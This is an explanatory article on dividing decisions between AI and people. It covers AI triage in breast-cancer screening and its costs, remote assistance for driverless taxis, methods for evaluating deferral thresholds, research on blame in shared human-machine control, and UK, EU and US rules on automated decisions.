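None of this is yet a national programme that leaves low-risk exams to software. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI in some form, largely because they lack staff.

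Counting readings also overstates the time saved, because examining a recalled woman takes longer than reading a normal mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* estimates that if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessing recalled women would take 10.8 person-years instead of 6.2, which would cancel the saving from replacing one of two readers. The increase in recalls in Spain was less than a third as large, so it probably used up only part of the time saved.

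### Which division costs least

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a programme that drops a reader leaves the decision to software. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography*, compare the costs of three arrangements for a healthcare organisation. A radiologist can read everything, the AI can decide everything, or the AI can clear exams with a risk score $r$ below a threshold $t$ and delegate the rest to the radiologist. Under delegation the AI never recalls anyone itself. The expected cost per exam is then

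$$c_a + \Pr[r \ge t]\,c_e + \Pr[r \ge t \text{ and the radiologist recalls}]\,c_f + \Pr[\text{cancer missed}]\,c_l$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of running the AI, $c_e$ the radiologist's fee, $c_f$ the cost of follow-up tests and $c_l$ the expected cost of litigation over a missed cancer.

Their estimates include a fee of $167, follow-up costs with a midpoint of about $1,918, and a litigation cost of $756,156 at the low end. The radiologists in their data caught 85.6% of cancers and recalled 9.5% of healthy women. If they are equally accurate at every level of risk, reading the exam of a woman whose chance of cancer is $q$ pays when

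$$0.856\,q\,(c_l - c_f) \;>\; c_e + 0.095\,(1-q)\,c_f$$

With these figures, a radiologist's reading is worth its cost if the woman's risk is above about 1 in 1,850. The average risk in the model is about 1 in 790, so the AI should clear only women whose risk is less than half the average. At the higher estimate of litigation costs, $1,157,866, the cut-off drops to about 1 in 2,800, so radiologists read more exams.

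The best arrangement depends on the AI, the radiologist and how common the disease is. Ahsen and colleagues call prevalence low when it is below $c_f/c_l$, the level at which recalling every woman costs the same as recalling none. An organisation that ignored the images would therefore recall nobody when prevalence is low and everybody when it is high. In the table, a radiologist is "worth the fee" if paying one to read every exam costs less than running an uninformative AI and following that policy.

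| Radiologist | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth the fee; also accurate enough, if the disease is rare | Radiologist alone | Delegation | Automation |
| Worth the fee but not accurate enough; disease rare | Radiologist alone | One or the other, never delegation | Automation |
| Not worth the fee but accurate enough; disease rare | Delegation | Delegation | Automation |
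| Not worth the fee, all other cases | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women cleared. With the costs above, a radiologist is "accurate enough" if this average exceeds about 54%. The radiologists averaged 88%, so breast cancer belongs in the top row. In the third row, an organisation pays for a radiologist who would be too expensive to use on every exam. That radiologist can still be worth paying for on the risky exams, because a reading is worth more when cancer is more likely.

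Ahsen and colleagues then tested the arrangements on 25,657 mammograms and 18 algorithms from a public competition. When AI and litigation costs were low, delegating with the best algorithm lowered the cost per exam from $497.92 to $343.69, or 31%. When they were high, the cost per exam fell from $553.10 to $456.53, or 17.5%, and delegation was the cheapest option for only the top four algorithms.

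These estimated savings are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best threshold on the same exams they used to measure the savings. They also based the AI's price on the competition's prize money, which is a poor guide to what a hospital would pay.

A larger problem is that the model applies the litigation figure, which is the average payment on a claim, to every missed cancer, as if every one ended in a payout. If only one in ten did, the formula's cut-off would rise to about 1 in 180, and the AI would clear women with more than four times the average risk. The model includes no other cost for harm to a patient whose cancer is missed, so an organisation that followed it literally would take less care wherever patients rarely sue. Ahsen and colleagues do treat liability as something policymakers can change, and show that higher litigation costs for machines than for people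 can shift the cheapest arrangement back towards radiologists.

Models that count health directly reach different answers. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and values each at £20,000:

| Compared with two human readers | Cost per woman | QALYs gained per woman |
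|---|---|---|
| AI replaces both readers | £160 less | 0.00009 |
| AI replaces one reader | £31 less | 0.00019 |
| AI joins both readers | £73 more | 0.00023 |

In the table, full automation is more cost-effective than keeping one human reader alongside the AI. The reader improves women's health slightly, adding 0.0001 QALYs per woman, but this gain is worth only £2 and costs an extra £129.

In the main scenario of *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, two radiologists read every exam that scores 8 to 10, and the gain is 10.8 QALYs. With one reader for every exam, the gain is 8.8. Having the AI alone handle scores up to 7 and one radiologist read the rest saves the screening budget the most money, but the gain falls to 5.2. That scenario removes readers from both low-risk and high-risk exams, so leaving low-risk exams to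 software can't explain all of the loss. The Spanish trial kept two readers for the riskier exams and found more cancers.

### A threshold belongs to its software

A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" depends on which exams the software scores as 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an old and a new version of one product on past exams. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the new version to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that updates its software without checking the threshold therefore changes its triage policy, even though the written rule stays the same.

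The images can change as well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

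### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can contact a person in an operations centre. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this *remote assistance* works. The published replies include letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and May Mobility about cars, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) about driverless trucks.

Waymo's software sends a request to a human agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could continue without an answer. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime. According to Waymo's letter, agents answer in seconds, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives. Agents work in a pool rather than watching particular cars, and each request goes to a free agent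 with the right training.

In most of these companies, the remote person doesn't drive:

| Company | What the remote person can do | Can they move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes outside its normal limits | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Only to get a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 mph; never used outside training by February 2026 |
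| Tesla | Advise, change the route, or nudge the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Most remote assistance is therefore an advice system with the usual roles reversed, in which the human recommends and the software can ignore the recommendation. May Mobility's approvals work more like a person enlarging the set of actions the software can choose from. Only Tesla's last resort and Waymo's unused tool resemble a handover of control.

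The companies rely on the software to reject bad advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The report cites the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated. The incident shows that a person who only gives advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre, though a single case can't show how often the software fails to reject bad advice.

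The senator's report also criticises connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its centres in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A tenth of a second probably matters little when a person takes several seconds to answer. The greater risk is that the traffic changes before the answer arrives, in which case safety depends on the same check that failed with the school bus.

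### How many cars one person covers

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo said in its letter that requests per mile have fallen, but it treats the numbers as trade secrets.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 human agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The ratio for cars on the road is lower, since not every car is out at once, but the company withholds that figure. Human Progress (2026) contrasts this staffing with China's, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since relaxed the rule. It argues that Waymo's low staffing shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

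The staffing figures can't show that. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so there are nearly 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. If a typical exchange took ten seconds, that would be enough for about ten exchanges per ride. The true rate may be far lower, but only the companies know it. The figures do rule out anything like continuous remote driving.

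An average is also a poor guide to how long cars wait when many send requests at once. Requests aren't independent, because a power cut that darkens the traffic lights affects every car nearby. Suppose 1,000 cars send requests at once during such an event, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents would clear 140 requests a minute, so the last car would wait about seven minutes. The wait could be longer, since only agents with the right training can take a given request.

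The companies' letters describe plans for such pressure but include no results from using them. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, and can call in more, move work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. If one of Waymo's centres stops working, its work moves to another. Aurora's trucks and Waymo's and Zoox's cars can pull over without human help. That protects each vehicle, but if hundreds of cars pull over in the same district, they may block other traffic, including ambulances.

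Fatigue may matter too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their stations. None of the letters includes error rates by hour, so we can't tell whether the longer shifts do harm. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

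Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This result combines the effects of the software and the remote staff, so it can't show whether the remote staff make the cars safer or whether the cars request help at the right moments.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Comparing average accuracy before and after an organisation introduces triage has a similar weakness, because the mix of cases may also change. Suppose doctors are right on 95% of easy cases and 82.5% of hard ones, and 60% of cases are easy, so they average 90%. A hospital then gives some cases to an AI, and accuracy rises to 91%. If the share of easy cases rose to 70% at the same time, the doctors alone would have reached 91.25%, so using the AI lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points.

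Even without such changes, an average over all cases understates the effect on the cases passed to people. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, start with an AI that handles every case, then have it pass some to people. If the AI's answers to those cases are still available, an analyst can compare them directly with the people's answers. The overall improvement equals the average gain on those cases multiplied by their share of all cases. If people take 10% of cases and are 20 percentage points more accurate on them than the AI would have been, overall accuracy rises by only 2 points.

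Often nobody knows what the other party would have done. The AI's answer may be unavailable for cases that went to a person, and there is no human answer for cases that the AI kept. Palomba and colleagues then use the threshold itself. Most triage systems give each case a score $k$ and pass it to a person when the score reaches a cut-off $\kappa$. A case just above the cut-off should be nearly identical to one just below it, except that a person decides one and the AI decides the other. The difference in accuracy at the cut-off therefore measures the effect of handing over:

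$$\tau = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} \mathbb{E}[\text{correct} \mid k] \;-\; \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} \mathbb{E}[\text{correct} \mid k]$$

Economists call this a *regression discontinuity*. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the cases just below the cut-off and people are right on 90% of those just above it. Then $\tau$ is 10 percentage points, and people should take more cases if they have time. If $\tau$ is negative, they should take fewer. When human time is limited, the best $\tau$ is the threshold rule's $t_b$, the smallest gain that justifies a human decision, rather than zero.

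The method assumes that the accuracy of each party would change smoothly across the cut-off. Data can contradict that assumption but can't confirm it. The method also assumes that handing over one case doesn't affect any other, which isn't true if people tire or a queue builds up. Its results apply only near the cut-off, so they can't reveal a problem among the cases the AI was most confident about.

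Palomba and colleagues tried both methods with seven triage systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. On the artificial data, the difference at the cut-off was close to zero where overall accuracy was highest, as it should be. On the real data, most of the differences were too uncertain to interpret, partly because few cases lay near the cut-off. An exception was a hate-speech dataset on which one system left 10% of posts to people, who were about 35 points more accurate at the cut-off.

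The direct comparison also showed differences that an overall average would hide. On chest X-rays, passing cases to people raised accuracy on those cases by up to 26 points for male patients. For female patients, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. A gain that is hard to detect may still be real, so Palomba and colleagues go too far in concluding that triage benefits men but not women.

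A taxi company could estimate the effect of human answers by comparing outcomes when the software was just unsure enough to request help with outcomes when it was almost that unsure. The raw difference would understate the effect, because the software settles most of its requests before anyone answers. The company would have to divide that difference by how much the share of moments with human input increases at the cut-off for requesting help. Outsiders can't do this because the companies withhold the request records.

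In breast screening, the obstacle is that cancer is rare among women near the cut-off. At the cut-off of 1 in 1,850 calculated above, 10,000 women would include only about five cancers. Cancers among women the AI clears might also take two years or more to appear. The Spanish trial largely avoided the problem because radiologists also read the exams that the AI had cleared. A programme in which radiologists no longer read all low-risk exams could still have them read a random sample.

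## Who is held responsible when control is shared

When a divided system harms someone, a log can usually show whether the human or the machine was in control, but that doesn't determine who caused the harm, whom people will blame, or who is legally liable. For example, newspapers might blame a driver who took the wheel one second before a crash that the software had already made unavoidable, even though the driver would have a good defence in court. Liability can also change how an organisation divides the work, as it did in Ahsen and colleagues' cost comparison for mammography.

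### Control at the moment of harm

In the earlier trip with three stretches of road, the machine could be in the wrong lane when it reached the heavy traffic. If the human took over there, the log would record the extra penalty while the human was driving, although the machine caused it.

A late handover has the same effect. Suppose a driver needs six seconds to regain control, and the software signals a handover four seconds before the car reaches a stopped lorry. The driver may have both hands on the wheel at the moment of impact, but only the software had a chance to prevent the crash. People can do the same to the software, for example by switching it on just as the car enters roadworks it can't handle.

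One way to separate cause from control is to ask who could have prevented the harm. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a strict version of this test, in which an agent is responsible if some action open to them would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. In its example, a driver was approaching a junction with a lorry behind him when the light turned yellow. He braked, and a collision followed. Driving on would certainly have avoided it, so he is responsible by this definition. Many people would not blame him for braking at a yellow light, so showing that someone could have prevented a harm does not settle whether they are to blame.

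The test also gives odd results when safety depends on both parties. Suppose a crash is avoidable only if the software warns early and the driver brakes at once, and neither does. Neither could have guaranteed safety alone, so nobody is responsible under the test. If either could have prevented the crash alone, both are responsible, but the test doesn't specify how to divide the blame.

### Who made the car late

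In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg replaced certainty with probability and tested whether people judge responsibility this way. In their simulation, a human and an AI share a car that has to cross an 8-by-8 grid of tiles to reach the human's workplace on time. Only the human knows which roads are closed, and only the AI knows which traffic spots are congested. Neither knows about an accident until the car is next to it. One of them starts driving, and at some point the AI asks the human who should drive the rest of the way.

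The model predicts the human's responsibility for arriving late from that one choice:

$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\,e + \alpha_3\,g + \alpha_4\,e\,g$$

Here $e$ is the probability that a sensible person with the same information would have chosen the other driver, and $g$ is the probability that the other driver would have arrived on time. The researchers fitted the weights $\alpha$ to participants' ratings. For the AI, the model uses the probability that the human would have arrived on time without help, and it assigns the AI more responsibility when it assigns the human little.

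Fifty people watched 16 trips that all failed and rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100. The trips came in pairs that looked the same except for one traffic spot, which determined whether the other driver would have succeeded. Participants held the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the other driver would have succeeded, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero.

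They also held the human more responsible when the choice was a poor one given what the human knew at the time. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human drove. But a version with $e$ alone predicted the ratings almost as well as the full model, and a version with $g$ alone was the worst of the six models. People seem to have based their ratings mainly on whether the human should have known better, and much less on whether the alternative would have worked.

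Time in control predicted participants' ratings of the AI better than the model did (correlations of 0.96 and 0.64), although those ratings varied little between trips. Participants also differed a lot from one another. Time in control best described how 21 of the 50 rated the human, while the full model was best for only three.

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI overall, which is reasonable in this task because the human had the final say on who drove. If a learned triage policy made that choice instead, some of the responsibility might move to whoever designed the policy, but the experiment had no such condition.

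### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame the human operator of an automated system for failures the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

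One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the pipe that clogged that night. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

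The operators did make mistakes, so the argument depends on how much blame they deserved compared with everyone else. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often it happens. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI, using the example of a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's harmful recommendation.

Researchers can keep the facts of an accident the same and change only who was in control. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a standby driver kills a pedestrian. People blamed the standby driver, whether human or machine, if it had steered into the pedestrian while the main driver was on a safe course. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and people blamed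 the human more than the machine.

The difference arose because people blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. In one study, a machine that was the main driver received a blame rating of 57 out of 100 with a human on standby, and 68 with another machine on standby. This is what we would expect if the human acts as a crumple zone. But the gap between the human's blame and the machine's varied widely. The human received about 17 points more in each of the first two studies, and 11 points more when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article. When a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles, the gap was only 2.6 points.

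A sudden request to take over produced a much larger gap. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Participants assigned the driver roughly 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. They rated distracted drivers as less able to prevent the crash than attentive ones, consistent with the evidence on takeovers, but blamed them about 10 points more. Blame did not clearly differ between drivers who had chosen to read the news and those who had drifted into a daydream.

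The request itself may explain part of this, because readers could take it as passing the duty to the driver, regardless of what the driver could still do. None of the stories had a control version with plenty of warning, so the study can't show how much a longer warning would have changed the blame.

The effect also appears outside driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, unfairly turned down loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the person being judged. They saw the AI as less free than a human to choose its actions,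 which statistically accounted for the difference.

Other experiments found no special leniency towards machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. The 628 participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Peng Liu and colleagues found a bias against machines. Their participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when a human driver did, according to SRA's *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*.

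These results are compatible if blame depends on the human's role. Liu's participants compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a human, and Meier's judged agents that worked separately. Blame shifted towards the human when the human was supposed to be watching the machine, or when nobody could tell who had made the mistake. This suggests that people should face less unfair blame when the machine alone is responsible for its own cases than when a human is the nominal backup, though none of these studies tested this directly. People may still blame the human even when the machine works alone. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites evidence that people assign some responsibility even to passengers in fully automated cars, partly for failing to foresee harm.

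### A car that asks its driver to take over

Lawmakers can decide in advance who is responsible in which states, as the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does for criminal offences that arise from the way a car is driven. Under the Act, the person in the driving position is a *user-in-charge* while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The car can issue a *transition demand* for that person to take control within a set period.

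| Situation when the offence happens | Can the user be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | No |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the period hasn't ended | No |
| The period has ended and the user hasn't taken over | Yes, unless the car broke the rules on what it must do if nobody responds |
| The user has taken over, but the offence results from something the car did earlier | Only if the user then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances |
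| The user has taken over and makes a mistake of their own | Yes |

The fourth row covers the car that reaches the traffic in the wrong lane. Under the Act, what the machine did before the handover is taken into account, and the human is judged by what a good driver could have managed from there. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues failed to apply a similar standard. A jury would probably have to apply the Act's standard after seeing a person at the wheel just before the crash.

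The user also has to prove that the car was driving itself and, in most cases, that the period for taking over hadn't run out. The car's records are therefore essential, and they also matter for insurance claims. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) names insurers' access to these records as one of the main unsettled questions.

The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, for example, or a user who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it shouldn't. While the immunity applies, the company that answers for the car, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for the driving, as JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains. If a car has nobody in position to drive, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee it. Using such a car without a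 licensed operator can lead to life imprisonment if it kills someone.

Drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet because it applies only in authorised vehicles, and the authorisation scheme is not expected until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles for judging whether a car is safe enough must go to Parliament before then, and Lightwood plans to present them in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The permit scheme for automated taxis and buses has been in force since May 15, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

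Self-driving taxis have been carrying passengers in London since September 3, 2026, with a safety driver at the wheel. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must compensate people hurt by a car that was driving itself, without anyone having to prove negligence. But a car counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that a safety driver's duty to monitor the car seems to rule out this route to compensation. If that is right, an injured person might have to show that someone was negligent, most obviously the safety driver.

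### Decisions that need a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally bars organisations from making decisions solely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand that a human step in.

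Under triage, an organisation has to satisfy this rule for every case the machine decides. If a lender's software decides 800 of 1,000 loan applications and staff decide the rest, those 800 decisions are still solely automated. Adding a human who only passes on the software's answer may not change that. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

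The UK relaxed its own limits on automated decisions in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as people can contest the result and get a human to intervene, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. This means the person affected by a decision can have it handed to a human, an option that the triage policies in earlier sections don't include. The safeguard works only if people notice that a decision was wrong and have time to challenge it.

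Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule their output, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. For most uses, the Act doesn't require a person to decide every case, so a system that divides decisions between a person and an AI could comply if someone can step in effectively. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

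These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Some US states assign particular decisions to people outright. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary, and reserves that judgement for licensed clinicians. Texas has banned automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. In Arizona, a medical director has had to review each denial personally since July 2026. (State insurance laws generally don't reach employers that fund their own health plans, so many American workers get no protection from these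 rules.)

Rules of this kind divide cases by outcome and not by difficulty. Software can still approve a request, but only a clinician can refuse it. Here are two requests with invented numbers:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the treatment is necessary | 1% | 55% |
| Software's answer | Deny | Approve |
| Machine's expected error $m$ | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Clinician's expected error $h$ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
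| Who decides under the threshold rule | Machine | Clinician |
| Who decides if only clinicians may deny | Clinician | Machine, if the insurer automates approvals |

The clinician gets request A, the easy case, while the machine keeps request B, which is nearly a coin toss. A lawmaker can defend this division by giving errors different weights. Request A should go to the clinician if a wrongful denial by the machine counts more than twice as much as a clinician's error. Leaving request B to the machine makes sense only if its wrongful approvals count less than a third as much as a clinician's error. That weight may be reasonable if a wrongful approval just costs the insurer money, but not if the unnecessary treatment is dangerous.

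The rule also makes denials more expensive for the insurer, because each one takes up a clinician's time. How well it protects patients depends on how long the clinician spends on each denial. A clinician who has to sign 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and is still the person who made the decision.
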